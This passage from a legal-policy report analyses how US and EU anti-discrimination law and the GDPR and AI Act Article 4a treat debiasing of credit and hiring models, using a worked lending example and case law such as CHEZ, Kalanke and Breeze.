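| Hiring, by race or sex | Text of Title VII | Low priority | Available |
| Hiring, by age | Supreme Court decision of 2005 | Low priority, but outside the June opinion | Available |
| Home loans | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | Low priority | Available |
| Other consumer loans | Disputed | None from the CFPB or FTC | Uncertain |

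Because the last two rows differ, a mortgage lender may escape a disparate-impact claim under the credit statute and still face one under the Fair Housing Act for the same conduct, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out. The housing department cannot remove that liability by rescinding its regulation, because the Supreme Court has read the Act itself to impose it. In the example, a woman with a short employment record can still sue if the lender makes home loans, but if it makes personal loans, she probably has no federal claim that any agency will support.

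In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together in *Mobley v. Workday* with a claim that Workday's screening tools disproportionately rejected older people. Employers can defend against age claims more easily than Title VII claims, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Plaintiffs in other cases will get less help from the government. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan prioritises disparate treatment. Commissioner Kotagal raised AI hiring tools when objecting to the change.

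State law is the other main source of liability. The FTC acknowledges that its statement does not override state or local law, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) makes the same point about the Office's opinion. State attorneys general can enforce state law without federal help, and they issued their own guidance in September 2026. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by scoring them partly on the average default rate at their college.

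Several states and cities have written rules specifically for automated decisions. Since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit showing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could use that ratio to support a claim.

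Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, hiring and other important decisions. As passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal impact. Its definition of discrimination excluded testing a system to find or prevent discrimination, and widening an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, the president criticised the Act, saying it might force models to produce false results. Colorado's legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have repeatedly debated rewriting it, so the original text is a useful example of how a state can protect debiasing but may not reflect what Colorado firms must do today.

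Federal law limits what a state can permit. Title VII overrides any state law that requires or permits what Title VII forbids, so a state could not authorise separate cutoffs for men and women on a hiring test. If the Supreme Court accepted the Office's constitutional argument, state disparate-impact laws would be vulnerable too, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states directly.

### Whether ending the liability ends the conflict

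If federal law no longer penalised unequal outcomes, a firm could keep its blind model and ignore the gap in outcomes. In that sense the conflict would disappear, because only the ban on using race or sex would remain. The lender in the example would lose its legal reason to adopt the fairness penalty, which lowers its profit by $240. It would still have a commercial reason to add the question about previous jobs, which raises profit by $720, but it might not think of asking it.

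A firm that still wanted to reduce its gap could be in a worse legal position than before. The *Ricci* defence requires strong evidence of disparate-impact liability, so fewer employers can use it as that liability narrows. If courts abolished the liability altogether, disparate treatment would still be banned, and an employer that rescored its applicants to close a racial gap could no longer defend itself by saying it was avoiding a disparate-impact lawsuit.

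The EEOC's 1979 guidelines offered another defence. An employer that examined its own practices and found an actual or likely disparate impact could respond with measures that took account of race or sex, without having to show that it had broken the law. If accused of discrimination over such a plan, it could plead that it had relied on the guidelines in good faith. That defence has been unavailable since 6 July 2026, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* notes that voluntary plans have not become illegal and that the case law is unchanged. *Weber* and *Johnson* therefore still apply, but an employer that misjudges their limits now bears the full legal risk.

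This loss of protection affects some methods more than others. Counting results by group never depended on the guidelines, and neither did adding a neutral variable that improves predictions, which a firm can justify on business grounds alone. The loss matters more for a fairness penalty, because the firm has to explain the lost accuracy. The FTC has separately proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the agency to withdraw it, arguing that the government should not be the arbiter of truth. If the FTC applied its proposal to lending, a model that deliberately raised the score for a short record from 75% to 78% would be an obvious target.

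The federal retreat may worsen the legal conflict for companies that operate nationally. An employer that uses one hiring model in Illinois and Texas must still avoid discriminatory effects in Illinois, while federal officials regard changing a model to alter racial balance as discrimination. Using a separate model in each state would not resolve the conflict, because the Illinois model would still have to comply with Title VII. The employer's safest choice would be an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups and a business reason for choosing it, if its developers could find such a model.

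## EU equality law: direct discrimination and positive action

Indirect discrimination remains unlawful in every EU member state, even as the US retreats from liability for unequal outcomes. A European lender therefore still has a legal reason to compare how many men and women it approves. But EU law is as strict as US law in restricting the use of sex or ethnic origin to make decisions about individuals, and European scholars, like American ones, disagree about which debiasing methods violate that restriction.

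Four directives contain most of the EU's equality rules. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the directives for national courts.

| Directive | Attributes | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services, including housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
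| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, but not education or the content of media and advertising |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, including occupational pensions |

The 2000 race directive prohibits banks from refusing people loans because of their ethnic origin. No directive prohibits refusing loans because of religion or age, although many national laws do. The attribute in the lending example is sex, so the 2004 directive applies.

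Unlike indirect discrimination, direct discrimination has no general defence, only a few exceptions. A film producer may cast only women in female roles, and a women's refuge may turn men away. Unusually, an employer can justify even direct discrimination based on age if it serves a legitimate aim of employment policy. Positive action is the exception that matters most for debiasing.

### What makes discrimination direct

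In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ put meters six to seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.70 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma herself, complained that she could not read her meter.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left that finding to the Bulgarian court, but its warning signs included the company's claim in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and its failure to offer evidence because it considered this common knowledge. A lender that marked down a postcode because of beliefs about the people living there would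 be in a similar position, even though a postcode is formally neutral.

Discrimination can also be direct when it relies on a criterion inseparable from the protected attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A language model that marked down loan applications for mentioning maternity leave would probably be directly discriminating for the same reason.

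A short employment record, by contrast, is similar to a gap in a CV. *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie*, a factsheet from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), describes an algorithm that rejects everyone with such a gap. The institute treats this as indirect discrimination because women interrupt their careers for children more often than men do. The blind model in the lending example does nearly the same thing, and 20 of the 80 applicants it refuses are men.

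*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. A model may combine dozens of permitted variables into a pattern that matches a protected group almost as closely as pregnancy matches women. If using such a pattern is direct discrimination, the firm generally cannot justify it, however accurate the model is. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing both whether something in the model can stand in for the protected attribute and whether the model uses it that way.

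The image networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained with a fairness penalty might meet both conditions, because they encoded sex clearly and some of their decisions depended on it. A method meant to remove discrimination could therefore cause direct discrimination. The Court has not said how closely a learned pattern must match a group before it counts as inseparable from the attribute.

### Accurate statistics are no defence

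The 2004 directive originally let member states exempt insurers from equal pricing if reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, and that an exemption with no end date could postpone equal treatment forever. As in the American pension case *Manhart*, accurate statistics did not make the practice lawful.

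Under the European Commission's December 2011 guidelines on the judgment, insurers may still collect data on customers' sex and use them to estimate total costs across a portfolio, provided that no individual pays a different price because of sex. They may also charge more for cars with powerful engines, although men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

The aware model in the lending example directly discriminates, however accurate its predictions are, because it refuses a man and accepts a woman with the same record. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that giving a model someone's sex may be lawful if it harms nobody. A medical model, for example, may need it because heart disease can present differently in women. The lender could argue that the aware model harms no men, since it approves the same 80 as the blind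 one. But EU law compares a person with other people, not with how he would have fared under an older model, so the refused man can point to a woman with the same record who got a loan.

In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a similar case. The finance company Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit for an online purchase. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the company relied on a statistical score based on sex, age, language and place of residence, without assessing his own financial situation. The score gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination (discrimination on several grounds). It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 that the company would pay only if it continued. Finnish law also protects borrowers against age and language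 discrimination, so the ruling goes further than the EU directives would.

Finland's anti-discrimination ombudsman, who had brought the case, does not object to automated scoring itself. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the ombudsman holds that statistics may not count for more than individual factors. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all credit scoring, because even an applicant's employment record matters only through statistics about earlier borrowers. A more workable reading is that a lender must judge applicants on facts about their own finances and conduct, such as their employment record, and not on their sex or native language.

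### The duty to use a less discriminatory model

A woman with a short employment record could bring an indirect discrimination claim against the lender. She would first have to show that the blind model puts women at a particular disadvantage. Approval rates of 40% and 80% would be strong evidence, but EU law sets no fixed ratio. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, points out that the American four-fifths guideline does not apply in the Netherlands. The comparison group also matters. If officials check small businesses in one sector for fraud, the right comparison is with the ethnic make-up of that sector, not of the whole country.

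Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The lender would need a legitimate aim. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) notes that the Court of Justice does not accept a purely economic one. Avoiding loans that people cannot repay would be a better aim than raising profit. The lender could also show that its rule is appropriate, because employment records help predict repayment.

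The rule would probably fail the necessity test. If a less discriminatory alternative exists, the lender must use it, and Weerts thinks an alternative can still be reasonable if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. The extra question about previous jobs improves the lender's predictions, so refusing to ask it would be hard to defend. The fairness penalty is less likely to count as a reasonable alternative, because it costs the lender a sixth of its profit, which is more than marginal.

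A court could also ask the lender to show it took reasonable steps to find an alternative. Weerts says firms should look at how well candidate models perform for each group. That makes choosing between finished models part of complying with the law, although no directive mentions such a choice.

The defence is harder to make when nobody can explain the model. Each criterion needs to be relevant to the decision, and a complex model may use a sensible variable in an absurd way. Weerts gives the example of a CV-screening model that has learned from past age discrimination to mark applicants down for more years of experience. An employer that could not explain this pattern could hardly show that it was necessary.

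### What positive action allows

The directives allow but do not require member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. Some countries do not extend this permission to private firms, so a lender that wanted to favour women would need a basis in national law. The Court of Justice has set the limits on these measures almost entirely in cases about women and jobs, so it is uncertain how the Court would treat such measures in credit.

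In *Kalanke* (1995), the parks department in Bremen, Germany, had two finalists for a section manager post, Eckhard Kalanke and a woman named Glissmann. A conciliation board found them equally qualified. Bremen's law required the department to choose Glissmann because women were underrepresented at that level. The Court ruled that the law went too far by giving women "absolute and unconditional priority". In its view, the law imposed equal results instead of promoting equal opportunities.

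The Court approved a milder rule two years later in *Marschall* (1997). Hellmut Marschall, a teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia, had applied for a promotion that the state meant to give to an equally qualified woman. The state's law also preferred women in a tie, but it allowed an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate favoured him. The Court accepted that some preference was justified because stereotypes about women lead employers to tend to promote men over equally qualified women.

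*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. The selection board ranked a man above a woman, but the university appointed the woman under a Swedish rule that favoured sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex unless the difference in merit was too great. The Court held that the rule was unlawful and would remain so even if it were limited to a fixed number of posts.

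Earlier the same year, in *Badeck*, the Court had allowed the German state of Hesse to reserve training places for women and to guarantee interviews to qualified women. These measures help women compete for jobs without deciding who gets them. A firm that uses a model to decide where to advertise training for women, for example, takes much less legal risk than one that uses it to favour women in the final selection.

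Under these cases, an employer must compare qualifications before it considers sex, and may prefer a woman only over an equally qualified man. Someone must also consider each candidate's circumstances and be free to set the preference aside, using criteria that do not disadvantage women. These requirements are difficult to automate. Weerts and colleagues ask whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 make two candidates equally qualified. A developer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie, but automatically preferring the woman in a tie would still omit the individual assessment. Adding human review would meet the Court's requirements only if the review was effective.

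Suppose an employer with few women on its staff uses the lending example's figures to fill 180 jobs. The 120 applicants with long records get jobs, which leaves 60 jobs for 80 people whose scores are identical only because the model has so little information about them. A rule that women win ties would give all 60 jobs to women, and *Kalanke* forbids such a rule. Under *Marschall*, the employer has to look more closely at the 20 men, which it could do by asking all 80 applicants about their previous job. Fifty women and ten men stayed in that job for at least three years, and 90% of them would do the new job well. These 60 people fill the remaining jobs, so the employer doesn't need to give women preference.

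National bodies can be more lenient than these judgments suggest. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Dutch human rights institute found the programme too broad, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount, but later approved a version restricted to disciplines in which fewer than 35% of staff were women. The Court of Justice has not reviewed the programme, and its opponents have a good argument under *Abrahamsson*.

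### Whether debiasing is positive action

Very few fairness methods are lawful if all of them count as positive action. Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, come close to this conclusion for hiring. They argue that training a model to select men and women at equal rates amounts to a quota. The training undervalues some people's qualifications and overvalues others' before anyone applies, so the employer never makes the objective comparison that *Marschall* requires. Poe and El Mestari do not object to measuring group results, which doesn't change any decision by itself, or to dropping a criterion that causes a gap.

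Their argument is strongest when the groups' true outcomes differ. In the variation on the lending example, 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women repay. A lender with a perfect model could then equalise approvals only by refusing men who would repay or lending to women who would default, and sex would be the only reason for those decisions.

But Poe and El Mestari also claim, wrongly, that debiasing is unnecessary when the data contain no difference between groups. In the main lending example, men and women repay equally often, but the blind model still approves them at different rates.

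Weerts and colleagues base their reply on such errors. They argue that people who call every correction positive action wrongly assume that the data, the model and the decision rule were neutral to begin with. The data may record a biased recruiter's opinions as if they were facts about applicants. The model may be less accurate for a minority because it was trained on few examples of them. Repairing either fault prevents discrimination without privileging anyone.

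Developers also tend to overlook the choices involved in the decision rule, which accurate predictions alone cannot settle. Austria's public employment service predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and gave less support to those with the best and worst prospects. The service called the system neutral. Sweden uses similar predictions to give more help to the people with the worst prospects.

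The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Weerts and colleagues accept that separate thresholds for men and women closely resemble quotas, and that forcing equal selection rates on groups whose true outcomes differ creates "hidden" quotas. The papers still disagree mostly about how often the recorded differences are true, which Weerts and colleagues acknowledge cannot be determined from the data alone.

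Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, address the dispute through the choice of fairness measure. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model can satisfy it by reproducing the recorded outcomes exactly. Suppose again that the lender's staff wrongly recorded a quarter of women's repaid loans as defaults. The files would show 84 men and 63 women repaying. A model that matched the files perfectly would have no errors for either sex, so it would pass any test that compares error rates, but it would turn down 21 women who are good borrowers.

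They argue that EU law aims at equality in practice, so a developer should have to justify using measures that take the existing distribution as given. They favour comparing selection rates, if necessary among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as qualifications. Poe and El Mestari object to developers using this kind of measure as a training target. The two positions are compatible if a lender uses selection rates to find a problem but does not force them to be equal. The lender would then have to investigate the cause of any gap.

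Weerts recommends that approach in her 2026 study. None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed in Dutch public and semi-public organisations used the standard debiasing methods. Several preferred to look for the source of a gap and fix it, by collecting better data or predicting a more suitable outcome. Weerts considers such repairs clearly preventive. She finds the boundary with positive action much harder to draw when a gap reflects real inequality in society.

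The women's short records could fall on either side of that boundary. If the lender's software had failed to count part-time jobs as employment, correcting the records would only remove an error. If the women had stopped work to look after children, the records would be accurate. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court held that an employer need not design its pension scheme around workers' family responsibilities. By analogy, the lender would have no duty to count years of childcare as employment. But it would still have to justify relying on employment records, given their effect on women.

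### The Breeze decision

Breeze is a Dutch dating app that shows users only a few profiles a day, so its matching algorithm largely determines whom they can meet. The company suspected that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than others. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct this, and whether doing so would unlawfully favour dark-skinned users.

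In September 2023 the institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and required to act. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. It did find indirect discrimination, because the algorithm learned from users' preferences and seemed to give dark-skinned people fewer chances. Users may choose whom to date, but the company is responsible for the service it offers. A correction would not be positive action, because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

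The decision supports Weerts and colleagues' position, but it is weak authority because the institute's decisions are only advisory. The institute also accepted Breeze's suspicions without statistical proof and did not examine whether the company could justify the algorithm. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify it, since finding good matches is a legitimate aim and a better algorithm may not exist. If so, the company would have been allowed, but not required, to make the correction. In 2025 the institute found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on Facebook by showing adverts for jobs such as receptionist mainly to women and for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men.

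The reasoning in *Breeze* would allow the lender to train its model with a fairness penalty to stop it from disadvantaging women. A man might cite *CHEZ* to argue that the lender directly discriminated against men by changing its model for reasons related to sex. But in *CHEZ* the company imposed a burden on a mostly Roma district, apparently because of a stereotype, whereas the penalised model gives a man and a woman with the same record the same answer and approves all 200 applicants. The man's claim would be stronger if the lender had limited money and used the penalty to reach a fixed share of women. The Court of Justice has not decided a case of either kind.

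### The six uses under EU equality law

| Use | Legal character | The lending example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting or inferring | Neither direct discrimination nor positive action, though data law, including Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 4a of the AI Act, may restrict it | Recording applicants' sex changes no decision |
| 2. Measuring outcomes | Neither | The lender may count 80 men and 40 women approved, and needs such figures to defend itself |
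| 3. Training | Neither if it repairs faulty data or a model's errors. Disputed if it forces equal rates on groups whose true outcomes differ | The fairness penalty is probably lawful, because identical records get identical answers |
| 4. Choosing between finished models | Neither, and sometimes a duty | The lender should adopt the model with the extra question |
| 5. Deciding on a person | Direct discrimination, unless a listed exception or lawful positive action covers it | The aware model and separate thresholds are unlawful without such a basis |
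| 6. Representing inside the model | Neither if it changes no decision. Probably direct discrimination if the model uses it to treat people differently | A language model may register that Maria is a woman but may not score her letter differently for it |

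## EU data law: the GDPR ban and Article 4a of the AI Act

EU equality law lets a lender count its approvals by ethnic origin, and often gives it a reason to do so. But the lender must know its applicants' ethnic origin to do this, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits collecting, storing or analysing that information unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act, which sets strict conditions, is the first exception designed for testing AI systems for bias to take effect, in July 2026.

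### What the ban covers

The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. In *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace this idea to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution, which advised against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination. An employer that never learns an applicant's religion can't reject her because of it. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes this as "preventive protection against discrimination". This protection works better against a prejudiced person than against a model that relies on proxies for the protected attribute.

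The GDPR's list of special categories only partly matches the list of attributes in the equality directives.

| Attribute | Equality directives | Article 9 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Political opinions, trade union membership | No | Yes |
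| Genetic data, biometric data used to identify people | No | Yes |

The ban gets in the way most for ethnic origin, the attribute that the equality directives protect in the widest range of fields.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that data on sex or age can occasionally fall under Article 9 too, because a broad reading might treat them as health, biometric or genetic data. Pregnancy is a health matter, so a lender that recorded which women had taken maternity leave might need an exception, although it could record their sex without one.

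### Estimates count as well

An EU lender would not avoid the ban by estimating ethnic origin from names and addresses instead of asking for it, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the Court of Justice interprets that word broadly. The US fintech platform that Coots and colleagues audited estimated race this way.

The leading case, *OT* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name. An ethics commission published part of each declaration online. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might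 be buying for someone else. A lender would therefore struggle to avoid Article 9 by arguing that its estimates of ethnic origin are sometimes wrong.

The Court has not extended this reasoning to its limit, where every surname and postcode would be special-category data and banks would need an exception to process any loan application. A more workable reading is that the ban applies once a lender uses a postcode to infer ethnic origin, but not while it uses the postcode only to send letters or value a house.

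Language models make that line harder to draw. A model that reads an applicant's letter may form an internal representation of her ethnic origin without being instructed to. Whether this counts as processing data that reveal ethnic origin is an open question. The question applies even more clearly to Karvonen and Marks's edit. The lender could prepare the edit without personal data, but the edited model would still calculate each real applicant's position along the direction for race.

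### Why the older exceptions rarely fit

Article 9 has ten exceptions, and explicit consent looks the most promising for a bias test, but consent is valid only if people give it freely. Someone who needs a job or a mortgage may fear that refusing to answer will count against them, and the organisation would struggle to show that their consent was freely given.

Relying on consent can also make the bias test inaccurate. Suppose the two groups in the lending example were an ethnic majority and an ethnic minority instead of men and women, with the same figures. The blind model approves 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority. If 40 of the 60 minority applicants with short employment records declined to give their ethnic origin and everyone else answered, the lender would count 40 approvals among 60 minority applicants, or 67%. It would measure a gap of 13 points instead of the real 40.

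The other possible exceptions are narrower. The exception for employment and social security does not cover lending, and employers can use it only where a law or collective agreement authorises the processing. The exception for legal claims suits a lender defending against a lawsuit better than one running a routine check. The exceptions for research and for "substantial public interest" both require a separate EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that permits processing sensitive data to debias AI.

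Some equality lawyers have suggested that the GDPR does not prevent organisations from collecting data to fight discrimination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius disagree, and the wording supports them, because courts read exceptions to the ban narrowly and the public-interest exception requires a law that nobody had passed. They conclude that the GDPR prohibits most use of sensitive data to test for discrimination, and that the EU or a member state could change this by creating an exception. In a 2023 talk, *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, they argued that an exception would let organisations test their systems, and that testing fits the idea of building non-discrimination into a system from the start. They also gave arguments against an exception, since people have reason to worry about who stores data on their ethnic origin or religion.

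### The duty to examine data for bias

The AI Act made the problem more urgent because it requires some organisations to look for bias. Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a bank loan or social benefits. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

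The duty applies especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A superficial check would miss the bias in the lending example. The data contain 100 men and 100 women, and 84% of each group repay, so the data look balanced. The provider would find the bias only by comparing repayment by sex among people with the same employment record, or by running the model and counting how many men and women it approves. Article 10 does not prescribe a fairness measure, so the provider has to decide how thoroughly to check for bias.

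The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

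Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight partner organisations, warns that this rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline. A lender that put its blind model into service in November 2027 and never changed it would have no duty under Article 10 to examine its data, though it would still have to comply with equality law.

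### How the permission changed

The original AI Act of 2024 paired the duty with a permission. Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It was the kind of law that the GDPR's public-interest exception requires. But the Omnibus deleted it on 27 July 2026, before it was due to apply on 2 August.

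Article 10(5) would also have left two gaps. It did not cover deployers, so a bank that bought its model from a software company could not have used data on its own applicants' ethnic origin to test the model. It also did not cover systems outside the high-risk category. Breeze, the Dutch dating app whose operator suspected that its algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users, probably falls outside that category.

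The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, would close both gaps with a new Article 4a covering providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It would also drop the word "strictly". The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and prepared no impact assessment. That description fits the revised deadlines better than it fits Article 4a, which would greatly increase the number of organisations allowed to process data on people's ethnic origin, health and religion.

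The data-protection authorities replied on 20 January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Both supported the extension in principle, reasoning that undetected bias may do more harm than the processing and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted the strict test restored for everyone. They also asked the legislators to limit the permission to sufficiently serious biases, give examples of systems outside the high-risk category, and clarify whether the newly covered organisations would be required to test for bias or only permitted to.

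The European Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*) restored the strict test only for providers of high-risk systems, but the final text restored it for everyone.

| Text | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers, and providers of other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 10(5), 2024 | Strictly necessary | No permission |
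| Commission, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Strictly necessary | Necessary |
| Article 4a, July 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |

The authorities got most of what they had asked for. Deployers and providers of other systems may process the data only to tackle the kinds of bias listed in Article 10, which are those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A recital gives the example of risk-scoring tools that public bodies use to assess applications for permits and licences. Article 4a(2) also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

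Because the permission already applies, a provider of a high-risk system has more than a year to test and correct the system before Article 10 requires it to do so. The Parliament and Council intended this gap to give providers time to prepare.

### The lender tests by sex

Suppose the lender in the example operates in the EU and wants to count its approvals by sex. Article 9 does not cover sex, so the lender needs no exception and Article 4a's conditions do not apply. It still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the applicants' interests, and it must tell applicants why it wants the information.

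These ordinary rules still impose limits. In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the French railway company SNCF Connect did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them train tickets. The company had wanted the titles to personalise its messages. Checking a loan model for discrimination is a much stronger reason to ask, but the same principle would stop the lender from using the answers for marketing.

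The lender can then count how many men and women each candidate model approves. It may keep the data for as long as testing requires, so it can repeat the count on new applicants. This would show whether a gap returns in live use, as one did with Amsterdam's welfare model.

### The lender tests by ethnic origin

Now suppose the figures are the same, but the two groups are an ethnic majority and an ethnic minority. The lender built the model itself, so it is both the provider and the deployer. Models that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The lender can rely on the first paragraph of Article 4a if the processing is strictly necessary and the lender meets six conditions and complies with the rest of the GDPR.

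1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data, and the lender applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation. It could replace names with codes and store ethnic origin apart from the loan files.
3. Only authorised staff who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the lender documents their access. The staff who decide on loans should not be among them.
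4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The lender's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The lender in this simple example might fail the first condition. Its blind model uses only the employment record, so the lender could calculate both approval rates from an anonymous survey asking applicants for their ethnic origin and the length of their record. With only four possible combinations of answers, nobody could identify a respondent. But a real credit model may use dozens of variables, and survey answers detailed enough to run through it would identify people.

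Other substitutes have similar limits. Invented applicants who differ only in ethnic origin reveal nothing about a model that doesn't receive ethnic origin as an input, because it treats them identically. Public statistics on the ethnic make-up of each postcode describe all its residents rather than the loan applicants among them. Van Bekkum accepts that a test on a broader group, such as migrants in general, is sometimes enough, but such a test can't show how a model treats a particular ethnic group.

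The strict necessity test also limits how many people's data the lender may use, and that number depends on the gap it is looking for. With n people in each group and an overall approval rate of 60%, the margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 2/n).

With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to establish a gap of 40 points. To measure the gap to within 3 points, the lender would need about 2,050 people in each group. Testing for a small bias may therefore require sensitive data from many more people than testing for a large one, and the lender should record why it needed that precision.

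The fourth condition matters most when one company builds the model and another uses it. A bank that buys its model can now test it under the second paragraph of Article 4a, subject to the same six conditions. If the bank finds a gap between ethnic groups, it can't send the applicants' ethnic data to the software company. It could report totals instead, or ask for several candidate models and compare them on its own computers. The bank also can't share the data with an outside auditor, unless "other parties" excludes contractors working under the bank's instructions. Article 4a does not define the term.

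The fifth condition makes continued monitoring difficult. Once the lender has switched to the model that approves 90 people from each group, it has corrected the bias and must delete its data on the applicants' ethnicity. It can keep the totals, which identify nobody. But it would have to collect new data, and justify doing so again, to find out a year later whether the gap has returned.

Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so the lender could use the data to train with a fairness penalty (use 3) or to choose between finished models (use 4), if that were strictly necessary. Choosing between models is easier to justify, because the lender needs the data only to count results. The aware model and separate thresholds (use 5) do not fit Article 4a, because they require every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the lender uses them, and the article allows only exceptional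 processing that ends in deletion.

### Objections to Article 4a

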